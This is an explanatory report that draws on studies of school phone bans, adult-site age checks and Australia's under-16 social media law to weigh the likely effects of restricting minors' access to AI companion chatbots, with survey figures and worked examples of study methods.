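# What school phone bans and social media age limits show about restricting minors' access to AI companions

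## AI companions, and why phone and social media rules serve as a test case

An AI companion is a chatbot that serves its user as a friend, confidant or romantic partner over time, whether or not its maker built it for that. The best-known example among teenagers is Character.AI. Michael Robb, who co-wrote a large American survey on the subject, says its users create a character or pick an existing one, such as a celebrity or an anime figure, and talk with it. General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, are assistants that companies sell for many tasks, from homework to translation. Governments have begun to bar minors from AI companions or to regulate how these chatbots behave with them. Most of these rules are too new for anyone to have measured their effects, so the debate about them draws on older rules for phones, social media and pornography.

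AI companions and general-purpose chatbots are easier to distinguish by definition than in use. *Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, classifies them by marketing. A product is a companion if its maker promotes it mainly as a source of friendship, emotional support or romance, and an "assistant" (the paper's word for a general-purpose chatbot) if its maker promotes it as a tool. Companions also tend to have a fixed personality and to agree with the user a great deal, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). But assistants now have memory, personalisation and a human-like way of talking, which is much of what makes a companion feel like one.

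Half of the Australian children who had used an AI assistant told Herbert and colleagues that they had used one for something personal, such as getting health advice or just hanging out and chatting. Assistant users were more likely than companion users to have sought personal advice (46% against 28%), while companion users were more likely to have role-played, flirted or chatted about their interests (43% against 28%). The companion percentages are based on fewer than 100 children. Talking about feelings or problems was about equally common with both. A lonely 14-year-old who confides in ChatGPT every night is using it as a companion, even though it is not marketed as one.

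### How many minors use them

In Australia, 79% of children aged 10 to 17 have used an AI companion or a general-purpose chatbot, eSafety reported in March 2026. While 78% had used a general-purpose assistant and 70% had used ChatGPT, only 8% had ever used a companion service, and 4% had used one in the previous four weeks. eSafety estimates that the 8% represents about 200,000 of some 2.5 million children. Companion use was somewhat more common among 13- to 17-year-olds (10%) than among 10- to 12-year-olds (6%).

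These numbers come from an online survey of 1,950 children in February and early March 2026. The researchers recruited the children through their parents, who belonged to a commercial survey panel, and set quotas so that the sample resembled the population in age, region, income and other characteristics. The 8% may well be too low, because a child who hides a companion from a parent has a reason to hide it from a survey that came through that parent. Herbert and colleagues acknowledge this incentive, and their data make such hiding plausible, since 85% of parents whose child had used an assistant knew about it, but only 43% of parents whose child had used a companion did.

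American figures for general-purpose chatbots are similar. In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reported that 65% of 9- to 17-year-olds had used one. More than a third of 9-year-olds had, and 73% had by age 13, the official minimum on the most popular chatbots. A survey of 5,500 students by the JED Foundation, a mental health group, found a higher figure of 90%, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026).

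Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) found that 72% of US teenagers had used an AI companion, nine times eSafety's figure for Australia. Most of the gap probably comes from the definition, since the American survey counted ChatGPT or Claude if respondents had used it as a companion. Narrower questions produce lower figures. In Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), 16% of teenagers had used a chatbot for casual conversation, and in Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), 37% of the 9- to 17-year-olds who used AI had discussed feelings or personal problems with it. There is no single correct figure, because "uses an AI companion" can mean opening a certain app or behaving in a certain way. Legislators must choose between the same two definitions when they decide which services a rule covers.

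### Rules on access and rules on design

An access restriction bars people below a set age from a service or a whole function of it. A minimum-age law is a statute that requires services to do this. Character.AI imposed an access restriction on itself in November 2025, when it ended open-ended chat for minors.

A design mandate lets people keep using a service but regulates what the service does, for instance by banning sexual content or claims to be human. It may protect only minors or everyone. New York's new law is a design mandate that, from January 2027, will prohibit a list of "unsafe" companion features in conversations with under-18s (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

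A design mandate for minors, like an age limit, only works if the service knows who is a minor, so it needs age assurance, meaning any method of establishing a user's age. The weakest is self-declaration, where the user types in a date of birth. Other methods estimate age from a face or from behaviour, or check a document. Australia's codes on age-inappropriate material, which have applied to chatbots since March 2026, let a companion service choose between preventing sexually explicit output altogether and checking ages.

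### Three precedents

School phone bans restrict a device in one place for a few hours. As recently as 2018, American schools mostly left phone rules to individual teachers, according to *Cell Phone Policies in Schools* (Prinstein and Evans, 2026). *Which States Ban or Restrict Cellphones in Schools?* (Prothero, Langreo and Klein, 2024, updated October 2026) now lists at least 40 states, plus Washington, D.C., that require school districts to limit or ban phones. UNESCO, the United Nations education agency, counted 114 education systems with a national ban in March 2026, or 58% of countries, up from 24% in June 2023 (Business Today, 2026).

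*Student Cellphone Bans Differ by Time of Ban and Place of Storage* (Wallace, 2026) sorts school phone bans by the hours they apply and where phones are kept. Pennsylvania's governor signed one of the stricter bans in October 2026. It covers lunch, recess and the time between lessons, with exceptions for medical need, disability and some approved teaching uses, according to *Map shows states banning phones in classrooms as Pennsylvania signs bill* (Greenwood, 2026). Schools must write a policy by the 2027-28 school year and are responsible for enforcement, which in practice depends on an adult noticing a phone. After school, students can use their phones again, with all the same apps.

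Australia's minimum-age law, in force since December 2025, requires social media platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent anyone under 16 in Australia from holding an account. According to the Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Social media minimum age*, the law covers services that exist largely so that users can interact with one another, that let users link to each other and post, and that have features such as algorithmic recommendations or endless scrolling. Messaging apps, online games and services mainly for education or health support fall outside the law, and a chatbot that talks with one person at a time appears to as well. Only the companies have a duty to comply, and they risk penalties of up to A$49.5 million, while children who get around the rule and their parents face no penalties. eSafety monitors compliance and the courts set any penalty, according to the department's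 *Social media minimum age fact sheet* (2026).

The third precedent concerns pornography. Louisiana introduced the first American age-check law for adult websites in January 2023, and 24 other states have followed, most of them with nearly the same wording. According to *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026), these laws require an adult site to verify that each visitor is at least 18, typically from a government-issued ID or credit card details. A box marked "I am over 18" does not suffice. Sites that don't comply face fines. Social media platforms that host some pornography are exempt.

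The sites' responses are useful to anyone drafting a chatbot law. Pornhub, the largest site, blocked all visitors, including adults, from most of the states concerned, but stayed open in Louisiana, where it uses an outside company to check ages. XVideos and XNXX, the next two largest free video sites, changed nothing and relied on the difficulty of enforcing a state law against a foreign company. This is non-compliance, a failure by the service to follow the law. Circumvention is evasion by the user, who may give a false age, borrow an older person's account or use a VPN, software that hides a user's location by routing traffic through a server elsewhere. Displacement is a move to another service or activity, such as from Pornhub to XVideos.

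None of the three precedents closely matches a companion rule. A teacher can see a phone, but no official is present when a teenager talks to a chatbot in a bedroom. A social network loses much of its appeal if a teenager's friends all leave, while a companion's appeal does not depend on friends. The precedents are still useful because people have measured their effects, in some cases with good data.

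### What a natural experiment can show

The clearest way to learn what a rule does would be to assign children to it at random, but governments seldom do that. Researchers instead look for a rule that affects some people or places and not others, and use the unaffected ones to estimate what would have happened without the rule. This is called a natural experiment. Researchers usually analyze it with a method called difference-in-differences, which takes the change in the affected group and subtracts the change in a comparison group over the same period.

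Suppose there are two regions, Northland, which bans phones in its schools, and Southland, which does not. Pupils in both fill in a wellbeing questionnaire, scored from 0 to 100, in the spring before the ban and again a year later.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northland (ban) | 60 | 63 | +3 |
| Southland (no ban) | 64 | 66 | +2 |

The estimated effect of the ban is 3 − 2 = 1 point. Looking only at Northland would overstate the effect as 3 points, because Southland also gained 2 points. Comparing the regions only after the ban might suggest that it did harm, because Northland was 3 points behind. But Northland had started 4 points behind.

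This estimate assumes that Northland would also have gained 2 points without the ban. Researchers can't observe that directly, but they can check whether the two regions' results changed by similar amounts in earlier years. If Northland had been catching up with Southland by a point a year for a decade, the ban's apparent effect would disappear.

The adult-site laws suit this method unusually well because they took effect in different states at different times. Brown and colleagues use a "stacked" version, in which they align the states by the date access closed, compare each with states that had no such change over the same weeks, and pool the results. A coincidence that distorted the comparison in one state, such as a holiday week, is unlikely to recur at every start date. Australia's account law took effect nationwide on a single day, so there is no unaffected Australian region to compare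 with. Researchers have to use slightly older teenagers or other countries instead, and both are imperfect comparison groups.

A survey before and after a rule, with no comparison group, is weaker still. The children are older the second time, and adolescents' moods and habits change with age regardless of the law. The result may also reflect a different season, closer exams or anything else that changed between the surveys. A comparison group would not fix another problem. Once a rule exists, the children under it have a new reason to deny breaking it, so their reported use can fall while their real use stays the same. Only records of actual behaviour, such as browsing logs, can show whether real use fell.

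Studies measure outcomes on different scales, so researchers convert effects into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average. When scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people fall within one SD of the average. If the wellbeing scores in Northland have an SD of 20 points, the ban's 1-point effect is 0.05 SD. On an exam with an SD of 100 points, an effect of 0.2 SD is 20 points, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to ahead of about 58% of it.

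### Dilution

A rule covers everybody below the age limit, but only some of them change what they do. Those who never used the service have nothing to give up, and others carry on using it. The rule's average effect shrinks as a result, which is dilution:

average effect = effect on those who change behaviour × share who change

If quitting a service improves a teenager's wellbeing by 0.2 SD, and a law persuades 10% of the teenagers it covers to quit while the rest gain nothing, the average effect across everyone covered is 0.2 SD × 10% = 0.02 SD. That is equivalent to 2 points on the exam above.

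An effect that small is very hard to detect. A simple comparison of two groups needs about 390 people in each for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 SD. For 0.02 SD it needs about 39,000 in each, because an effect ten times smaller requires a sample a hundred times larger. So when a study of a few thousand teenagers finds "no effect" of a law, that result may be consistent with either a real benefit for those who quit or no benefit for anyone.

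Researchers can estimate a rule's effect on the people who changed their behavior by dividing the average effect by the share who changed. The uncertainty grows by the same factor. If one in ten changed, an estimate of 0.02 SD, give or take 0.03, becomes 0.2 SD, give or take 0.3. The calculation also assumes that the rule doesn't affect those who ignore it. That is doubtful for social media, because a teenager who stays may find that friends have left. The people who obey may also not be typical. If light users quit and heavy users stay, researchers learn little about the effect on heavy users, who are often the ones legislators had in mind.

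Much therefore depends on adherence, the share of the restricted age group that stays off the service. For AI companions, the number of users also limits what a ban can do. If only 8% of Australian children have ever used a companion service, even a perfectly enforced ban on those services could change the behaviour of at most about 8%. If quitting benefited each of them by 0.2 SD, a figure chosen for illustration, the average benefit over all children would be 0.016 SD. A rule that covered personal use of general-purpose chatbots could affect around 39% of children, since 78% have used an assistant and half of those have used one for personal purposes.

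An average over all children would also hide which children a ban would affect most. Herbert and colleagues found that 17% of children with a diagnosed mental health condition had used a companion, against 7% of children without a disability. The figure was 27% among teenagers who identified as gay, bisexual or otherwise not straight, a group of only 96 respondents, and 8% among straight teenagers. The outcome of a ban depends more on whether companions help or harm these children than on how they affect the typical 12-year-old, who has probably never used one.

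## School phone bans and their effects on learning, wellbeing and behaviour

There is more data on school phone bans than on the other two precedents. Schools routinely record test scores, suspensions and absences, and location-data companies can estimate how many phones are active in a school. One team has also assigned a ban at random. Most of the research dates from 2025 and 2026, because strict bans became common in the United States only after 2023.

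Studies of school phone bans have reached different results, partly because each made a different comparison. American schools that locked phones away saw almost no change in test scores, while schools in Rio de Janeiro saw a clear gain. In England, pupils reported much the same wellbeing whether their school's phone rules were strict or lenient.

### How much phone use the bans removed

A phone ban can only help or harm students if they stop using their phones. *The Effects of School Phone Bans* (Allcott, Baron and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed American study, examines schools that use fabric pouches with magnetic locks, sold by a company called Yondr. Students seal their phones in the pouches when they arrive and carry them all day. The pouches open only on magnetic bases around the building, normally when lessons end. Nearly 5,000 American schools used them by 2026. The study uses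 Yondr's sales records to identify when each school started.

Schools chose whether to buy pouches, and those that did differed from the rest. About 58% were in cities, compared with 27% of the others, and their test scores were already lower. Allcott and colleagues therefore gave more weight to the schools without pouches that most resembled the buyers. They then used difference-in-differences to compare changes over time in the two groups, covering schools that started using pouches in the 2022-23, 2023-24 or 2024-25 school year. Test scores in the two groups had followed similar paths before the pouches arrived. The team had also published its analysis plan in advance, which limited its ability to select favourable outcomes afterwards.

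Nobody directly records how much students use their phones at school, so Allcott and colleagues used two rough measures. One came from Advan, a data company that collects location signals, or "pings", from about 35 million phones, mostly while people are using an app that requests their location. Between 10 and 11 in the morning, when most students are in lessons, phone activity in schools using pouches fell by about 16% in the first year. The researchers estimated a drop of roughly 30% by the third year. Student use probably fell by more, because the pings also come from teachers' phones and can come from phones inside pouches.

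In the other measure, a survey, teachers reported a far bigger change, with the share of students using phones in class for personal reasons falling from 61% to 13%. These figures are based on recollection, and even teachers in schools without pouches reported a drop of 25 percentage points.

Florida banned phones during lessons in 2023, and one of its school districts, among the ten largest in the country, extended the ban to the whole school day, including lunch. Students had to keep their phones silenced in their bags, but the phones were not locked away. From September, staff could confiscate a phone until the end of the day and punish its owner, up to suspension. Figlio and Özek (2026), in *Can Banning Cellphones Save Student Learning?*, used the same kind of location data and subtracted the activity on days when only staff were in school. Daily phone visits per 100 high school students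 fell from 46 to 10, then rose to 13 in the second year. In middle schools they fell from 62 to 31 and then to 24. The high school drop looks steeper than the one in pouch schools, probably in part because the Florida figures try to exclude staff phones.

Enforcement was patchier in Rio de Janeiro, which banned phones in classrooms in August 2023 and throughout the school day in February 2024. For *The Educational Impacts of School Phone Bans*, Lichand, Moreno-Louzada and colleagues (2026) surveyed school principals about phone use before and after the ban. Among schools without a strict rule of their own before the ban, the share where most or all students used phones in class fell from 52% to 19%. Nearly all of these schools let students keep their phones in their bags or pockets, and 83% of all principals reported trouble implementing the ban. One principal said that students would ask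 to go to the toilet to get at their phones.

### Learning

Locking phones in pouches hardly changed the average student's test scores. Allcott and colleagues estimate the effect over up to three years at −0.002 standard deviations (SD) and can rule out a gain of more than about 0.008 SD. A gain of that size would move a student from the middle of the class to ahead of 50.3% of it.

The average hides a small difference by age. Maths scores in high schools rose by 0.024 SD, or about 0.9 percentile points, while combined scores in middle schools fell by about 0.012 SD. The paper offers two speculative explanations. One is that younger students have less impulse control and may replace the phone with another distraction. The other is that middle schools, where phone activity fell less, may have benefited less from the ban while still having to enforce it.

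The pouches did not end phone use entirely, so a perfectly obeyed ban might do more. Allcott and colleagues estimated how much more, assuming that gains grow in proportion to the fall in phone use. If pouches cut use by 80%, as teachers' answers imply, ending it would raise scores by at most 0.01 SD. If pouches cut use by only 20%, a deliberately low figure taken from the location data, the limit would be 0.04 SD. Their estimates changed little when they used a different comparison group. Barshay (2026), in *Three studies in a row show teeny-tiny or zero academic gains*, still reports a near-zero academic result after a revision in September 2026.

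#### The dispute over 0.01 SD

In November 2026 a second national study of pouches seemed to contradict the first. *Phone-Free Schools and Achievement Growth* (Burland, Carminucci and colleagues, 2026) followed 3.3 million students in 4,600 schools from 2021-22 to 2025-26. It used each student's own scores on a single test taken in many states, whereas Allcott and colleagues used school averages from different state exams. Burland and colleagues found that pouches added about 0.01 SD a year to students' growth in both maths and reading, which they equate with one or two weeks of extra teaching.

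News coverage treated the result as a success for phone bans, Barshay writes, although the combined gain was only 0.0087 SD. Allcott and colleagues could rule out only gains above 0.008 SD, almost the same figure, so the two studies' results barely conflict on the size of the effect. The dispute is over whether such a small gain matters. Barshay recalls being taught in graduate school that even 0.1 SD is quite small. Thomas Kane, a Harvard economist who co-wrote the newer study, replies that a pouch costs only about $25, while tutoring that raises scores by much more can cost thousands of dollars per student.

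Kane's argument is stronger if the gains add up over the years. Burland and colleagues found that the extra growth continued after the first year, so ten years of phone-free schooling might raise scores by 0.1 SD. The pouch study does not support this. Its estimates for the second and third years were slightly below zero, though too imprecise to exclude a small gain, and scores fell modestly in the schools that had used pouches longest. Both results could be right, because Burland and colleagues measured growth from autumn to spring. Gains that students made during the year and lost over the summer would count in their figures but would not build up in yearly state exams.

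The study's press release, *Strict Cell Phone Bans Restore 1–2 Weeks of Student Learning Each Year*, from Harvard's Center for Education Policy Research, goes further, suggesting that phone use in school may account for half of the decline in American eighth-graders' scores since 2013. Before the pandemic, scores fell by 0.010 to 0.016 SD a year, and the bans raise them by about 0.01 SD a year. The suggestion is possible, but the similar size of the two figures is weak evidence that phones caused the decline, because bans could raise scores by that amount even if something else had lowered them. Other researchers blame the spread of educational software or weaker pressure on schools to raise test results.

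Burland and colleagues also found that under strict bans, fewer students suffered a large loss in reading over the year, whether they had started the year strong or weak. This may matter more than the average effect. If it holds up, bans mainly prevent some students from having a bad year and do little for everyone else. They also found effects of similar size for statewide bans that began in 2025-26, but they are cautious about crediting the laws because trends in the states with bans already differed from those in other states.

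#### Florida and Rio de Janeiro

The ban took effect in every school in the Florida district at once, so Figlio and Özek had no schools without a ban to use as a comparison. Instead, they ranked schools by phone activity in the spring before the ban and compared the top third with the bottom third, since a ban should have a larger effect where students used phones more.

By the end of the second year, average scores across the district were about 3.5 percentiles above their level in the last spring before the ban, but most of that rise could have happened anyway. Comparing schools gives a better idea of the ban's effect. Scores did not change significantly in the first year, but in the spring of the second year, students in high-use schools had gained 1.1 percentiles (roughly 0.03 SD) more than students in low-use schools. Boys gained 1.4 percentiles and middle and high school students 1.3,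 while girls and elementary school pupils showed no significant gain. In Chalkbeat's *A new study confirms a hunch*, Figlio called the improvement "meaningful but not game-changing".

Rio's ban likewise covered all schools, and Lichand and colleagues compared schools that had been lenient with schools that already had strict rules of their own. In quarterly tests over the two years before the ban, the gap between the groups stayed roughly constant. The classroom ban of 2023 made no clear difference. After Rio extended the ban to the whole day, students in the formerly lenient schools gained 0.06 SD relative to the others (0.077 SD in maths and 0.045 SD in Portuguese). Low achievers gained the most. The city introduced harder tests at about the same time, but all its schools took them.

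The paper also gives a much larger estimate of the ban's full effect, about 0.2 SD. On the principals' measure, phone use fell by 23.9 percentage points in schools that were already strict and by 34.2 points in formerly lenient schools, a difference of 10.3 points. If the extra 10.3-point drop had an effect of 0.06 SD, each point accounted for roughly 0.006 SD, and the full 34.2-point drop would have had an effect of 0.2 SD.

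That would equal the gain from smaller classes in a well-known American experiment with young children. It is also more than three times the 0.06 SD difference that Lichand and colleagues observed, which is the more reliable figure. The calculation relies on principals' memories of how many students had used phones, and it assumes that every point of reduction brings the same benefit in every school. Lichand and colleagues call it illustrative.

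#### A randomised trial, and older studies

Sungu, Choudhury and Bjerre-Nielsen ran the trial that comes closest to establishing cause and effect. For a semester, they randomly assigned groups of students at ten Indian higher education institutions either to put their phones in a box at the start of each lecture or to carry on as usual, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Classroom Cell Phone Bans Boost Grades*. The paper's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *A new RCT on banning smartphones in the classroom* (2025), gives an average gain in grades of 0.086 standard deviations (SD) among nearly 17,000 students, while Knowledge at Wharton gives 0.07 SD. First-year students, students outside science and technology and weaker students benefited most. The news site Silicon Canals reports a gain of 0.161 SD for students with low previous grades.

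Grimoire Manor's blog post *Did a Large Study Really Provide a "Ringing Endorsement" of School Cellphone Bans?* dismisses the effect as so small that it was probably statistical noise. But even a small effect can be too large to attribute to chance. If the researchers had assigned 17,000 students individually, chance alone would typically have produced a difference of about 0.015 SD, and the gain was more than five times that. They assigned whole groups, which makes chance differences larger, but the post gives no reason to think those differences were large enough to explain the result. A better objection is that the students were adults in lecture halls, and the ban covered only the lectures.

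Lichand and colleagues report that earlier European studies also had mixed results. Beland and Murphy (2016) found that bans in English schools raised exam scores by 0.07 standard deviations, mainly among low achievers, while Kessel, Hardardottir and Tyrefors (2020) found no effect in Sweden and could rule out even small gains. In Norway, Abrahamsson (2026) found better grades and mental health among girls, and less bullying.

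| Study | Who had the stricter rule | Compared with | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allcott and colleagues | US schools with lockable pouches | Similar schools without pouches | −0.002 SD on average; +0.024 SD in high school maths |
| Burland and colleagues | US schools with lockable pouches | Similar schools without pouches | About +0.01 SD a year |
| Figlio and Özek | Florida schools with heavy phone use before the ban | Schools in the same district with light use | No clear change in year one; about +0.03 SD in spring of year two |
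| Lichand and colleagues | Rio schools that had been lenient | Rio schools that were already strict | +0.06 SD |
| Sungu and co-authors | Indian students who handed in phones at lectures | Randomly chosen students who kept them | +0.086 SD |

Together, these studies suggest that phone bans are more likely to improve learning slightly than to harm it. In American schools, the gain is plausibly between zero and about 0.03 SD, which is far less than many parents expect and hard for any single school to notice in its results. Studies in Brazil and India, and the older English study, found gains of 0.06 SD or more.

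### Suspensions, absences and resentment in the first year

The clearest drawback of a ban is a rise in suspensions right after it starts. In schools that adopted phone pouches, the suspension rate rose by about 16% in the year of adoption. Allcott and colleagues use California's figures to translate this into about five more suspended students in every 1,000. The increase faded in later years. It generally appeared whether schools adopted pouches in 2022-23, 2023-24 or 2024-25, so it does not seem to be specific to one year.

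In the Florida district, the suspension rate in the first month of enforcement was 25% higher than in the same month a year earlier. It stayed high for the rest of the school year and returned to its old level in the second year. In schools with heavy phone use, in-school suspensions of Black students rose by about 30%, while those of white and Hispanic students did not change significantly. Black students' test scores also rose slightly less than white students' did, and Figlio told Chalkbeat that Black students seemed to be getting "fewer of the benefits" and more of the punishment.

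The rise could be due to enforcement, since punishing students for breaking a new rule adds to the total even if behaviour is no worse. Or it could be due to students interacting more without their phones, which can mean more conversation but also more fights. The timing in Florida suggests that enforcement played a large part, because the jump came when staff began to issue punishments, shortly after the ban started.

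If so, schools can partly avoid it. Charles Longshore, then assistant principal of a middle school in Alabama, told Chalkbeat that his school did not suspend students who broke its ban. Staff kept the phone until a parent collected it, which could take days because many parents worked several jobs. He reported far fewer fights afterwards, and the number of students he referred to summer school fell from about 80 to 20, although state test scores did not change much. This is one administrator's account of one school, with no comparison, but it shows that a strict ban does not require suspensions.

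The evidence on attendance is mixed. Figlio and Özek found that unexcused absences fell by 5% to 10% in schools with heavy phone use, and calculated that this could explain nearly half of the improvement in test scores in middle and high schools. Allcott and colleagues found no lasting change in attendance, and could rule out an increase of more than 0.056 percentage points. Their national attendance rate also reflects absences for illness, family trips and suspensions, so a fall in truancy in some schools could easily be too small to show up in it.

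Students also dislike strict bans. Allcott and colleagues asked American families about keeping phones in lockable pouches all day, and on a scale from −1 (oppose) to 1 (support), parents averaged 0.37 and their children −0.35. Scientific American's *School cell phone bans may boost student well-being—but not test scores* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 73% of teenagers opposed all-day bans, though 41% supported a ban during lessons. Opposition may weaken once students experience a ban. According to the abstract of the Indian trial, students who had handed in their phones were substantially more supportive of restrictions than those who had not.

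### Wellbeing

Supporters of phone bans often care more about mental health than about grades. The evidence on mental health is thinner, and the most quoted finding is weaker than it sounds. Allcott and colleagues surveyed students on feelings such as happiness, safety, sadness and worry. In the first year that schools used phone pouches, students' wellbeing fell by about 0.2 SD relative to schools without them. By the third year, it was 0.16 SD higher. For comparison, an experiment that paid adults to leave Facebook for four weeks raised their wellbeing by 0.09 SD.

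The most natural interpretation is that students suffer at first and then benefit. Thomas Dee, a Stanford education professor who co-wrote the study, takes roughly this view in *National study of school cell phone bans shows benefits are not immediate* (Zaske, 2026). He calls the early experience "sobering" but sees signs that benefits may come as schools adjust. His co-author Matthew Gentzkow suggests that this may be because students without phones talk and play together more at lunch and between lessons.

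But the fall and the later rise did not occur in the same schools. Only schools that adopted pouches in 2022-23 had a third year to measure, and their students' wellbeing had hardly changed in the first year. The sharp fall came mainly from schools that adopted pouches in 2024-25, for which the study has only one year of results. Those schools may recover, or they may differ from the early adopters in some way that makes pouches harder on their students. The study acknowledges that it cannot tell which. The average effect over all years and schools is negative, though it could easily be zero. The wellbeing data also cover only a small, self-selected group of schools that had bought a particular survey service.

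The evidence for first-year disruption is therefore much stronger for suspensions than for wellbeing. The same surveys showed no clear change in how likely students thought a schoolmate was to bully them online. Students also did not report paying more attention in class, but that result is unreliable because attention trends in the two groups already differed before the pouches arrived.

*School phone policies and their association with mental wellbeing* (Goodyear, Randhawa and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,227 pupils aged 12 to 15 at 30 secondary schools in England. Twenty schools banned recreational phone use during the school day, and ten allowed it at least at some times. The average wellbeing score was 47 on a scale from 14 to 70. After adjustment, pupils at schools with bans scored about half a point lower, a difference well within the margin of error (2 points lower to 1 point higher).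 Pupils in the two types of school were also similar in anxiety, depression, sleep, exercise and attainment.

Goodyear and colleagues designed the study to detect a difference of 3 points, the smallest that would matter clinically, so it could not detect the much smaller effects found elsewhere. The data do not exclude a benefit of 1 point, which would be about 0.12 SD, more than the Facebook experiment produced.

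Goodyear and colleagues found that pupils in schools with strict phone policies spent about 40 minutes less on their phones during school hours, according to the phones' usage logs, and about half an hour less on social media. They found no evidence of a difference over the whole weekday or at weekends. Some pupils may have made up the time after school. Across the whole sample, whatever the school's policy, pupils who spent more time on their phones tended to have worse mental health, but this may be partly because unhappy teenagers use their phones more.

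The Indian trial produced a similar result with a stronger method. Handing in phones at lectures raised grades but did not significantly change students' wellbeing, overall digital use or experience of online harassment. A ban that lasts a few hours may cover too little of a young person's day to affect their mood much, even when it helps them follow a lecture.

Teachers and other school staff tend to be more enthusiastic about phone bans than these numbers would lead us to expect. Brazil banned phones in schools nationwide in January 2025, and Stanford University (2026) reports that six months later students, teachers and staff all saw children as more present and engaged. These surveys capture effects that test scores miss, such as noisier lunchrooms. But respondents know about the ban and often support it, which may bias their answers.

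Apart from Norway's finding on girls, there is no good evidence so far that school phone bans improve mental health, and the pouch study leaves open the possibility of a bad first year. The gains for learning are small, but several teams have found them with different methods, which has not yet happened for wellbeing.

### Why the results conflict

Studies of phone bans rarely compare the same two policies. In England, Goodyear and colleagues compared 20 strict schools with ten lenient ones. Nine of the lenient schools allowed phones only at breaks or in certain areas, and 16 of the strict ones let pupils keep phones in their bags. Hardly any of the 30 schools let pupils use phones freely in lessons. The study therefore measured the difference between allowing and not allowing phone use at lunch, which provides little evidence about moving from open use to a full ban.

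In the United States, most schools that bought pouches already had some phone rule, usually that phones stay out of sight, and many schools without pouches tightened their own rules too. Both facts would tend to make pouches look less effective than they would compared with no rule at all. But when Allcott and colleagues limited the comparison to schools that reported no recent policy change, the average effect on test scores was still close to zero, though the estimate was less precise. The comparison group therefore cannot explain the whole gap between the pouch study and Rio.

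Stricter enforcement does not explain the gap either, because pouches are among the strictest measures in use and produced the smallest gains. In Rio, where students kept phones in their pockets and one in five formerly lenient schools still reported that most students used them in class, scores rose by 0.06 SD. Yondr rates how well each school carries out its programme, and Allcott and colleagues found no consistent link between those ratings and results. Some enforcement is necessary, since a ban that nobody obeyed would do nothing, but beyond that point what students do instead may matter more, because a student who switches to watching videos on a laptop gains nothing from the ban.

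Age should matter too, but the findings are inconsistent. The pouch study found slight losses in middle schools and gains in high school maths. In Florida, middle and high school students both gained, and in Rio the students who gained were in grades 6 to 9, with the largest effects in grades 7 and 8. If the middle school losses came from younger teenagers replacing phones with other mischief, the same should have happened in Florida and Rio. It seems more likely that bans help most where phones had badly disrupted lessons. Lichand and colleagues found the smallest gains among the youngest students, who had used phones less before the ban, and the oldest, whom schools found harder to control.

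The length of follow-up matters because the harms of a ban come early. Had Figlio and Özek stopped after one year, they would have reported more suspensions and no academic gain. Many of the pouch schools started in 2024-25, so their only results come from a year when staff and students were still adjusting to the rule. But more time does not always help. Test scores fell slightly at the earliest pouch schools, which have had the longest to adjust, and rose slightly in the first year at schools that adopted pouches in 2024-25. Dee told Education Week (2026) that people are now more likely to see phone bans as being in their own interest, which might make recent bans work better, but the wellbeing results were worst among the latest adopters.

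The English study differs from the others in a more basic way because it compared schools at only one point in time, like a comparison of Northland and Southland made only after the ban. Goodyear and colleagues chose schools that were alike in size, poverty and other characteristics, but could not know what the pupils had been like before each school set its policy. The pouch, Florida and Rio studies avoid this problem by following the same schools over time, and the Indian trial does so by random assignment. Where their results conflict with the English study's, they deserve more weight.

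## Australia's under-16 account ban in surveys before and after

Australia's minimum-age law applies nationwide and at all hours, not just during the school day as school phone bans do, so it is the closest existing test of a law that would keep minors off AI companions. Two research teams surveyed young people shortly before the law took effect on 10 December 2025 and again about three months later. Both found that most under-16s were still using social media, many of them through their own accounts.

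### What the law requires

Platforms must take reasonable steps against both new and existing under-16 accounts. In November 2025 eSafety named ten services that it believed the law covered: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. According to eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), a court would settle any dispute over whether the law covers a service, unless the minister had made a rule on it.

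Companies can choose their method of age assurance, but eSafety told them in 2025 that a self-declared age was not enough on its own. It also told them to stop children from changing their stated age or opening new accounts, and to offer a fair way to appeal. Before the law, most platforms set their minimum age at 13.

The law does not penalise children or parents. It also lets anyone watch YouTube without logging in, so a child who loses an account can keep watching without the company breaking the law. This gap would matter less with AI companions, because a chatbot cannot continue a relationship from one conversation to the next without identifying the user.

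### Millions of accounts removed

The law looks most effective when measured by the number of accounts removed. By mid-December 2025, platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, according to the Australian government. A year later, Meta said it had blocked 1,536,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts since the law began, The Straits Times reported in *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026).

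Of the 1.5 million accounts Meta blocked under Australia's under-16 rule, about 1,059,000 were on Instagram and 477,000 on Facebook, according to GeekRadar's *Meta blocked access to 1.5 million accounts under Australia’s under-16 rule* (2026). Meta had blocked more than 500,000 in the first weeks, and its total roughly doubled between the end of June and the end of November 2026.

Children's answers to eSafety's survey suggest a much smaller change. Before the law, every 100 children aged 10 to 15 had about 136 accounts on the ten platforms, counting at most one per platform and only platforms they had used in the past four weeks. Three months after the law began, they had about 110. Australia has roughly 1.9 million children of this age, based on eSafety's estimate of 2.5 million aged 10 to 17. The number of accounts in use therefore fell from about 2.6 million to 2.1 million, a drop of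 about half a million. By then, platforms had removed more than nine times that many accounts.

Meta's Instagram figure is just as hard to reconcile with the survey. Before the law, about 22% of children, or roughly 400,000 nationwide, had recently used their own Instagram account. Meta has since blocked more than twice that many Instagram accounts.

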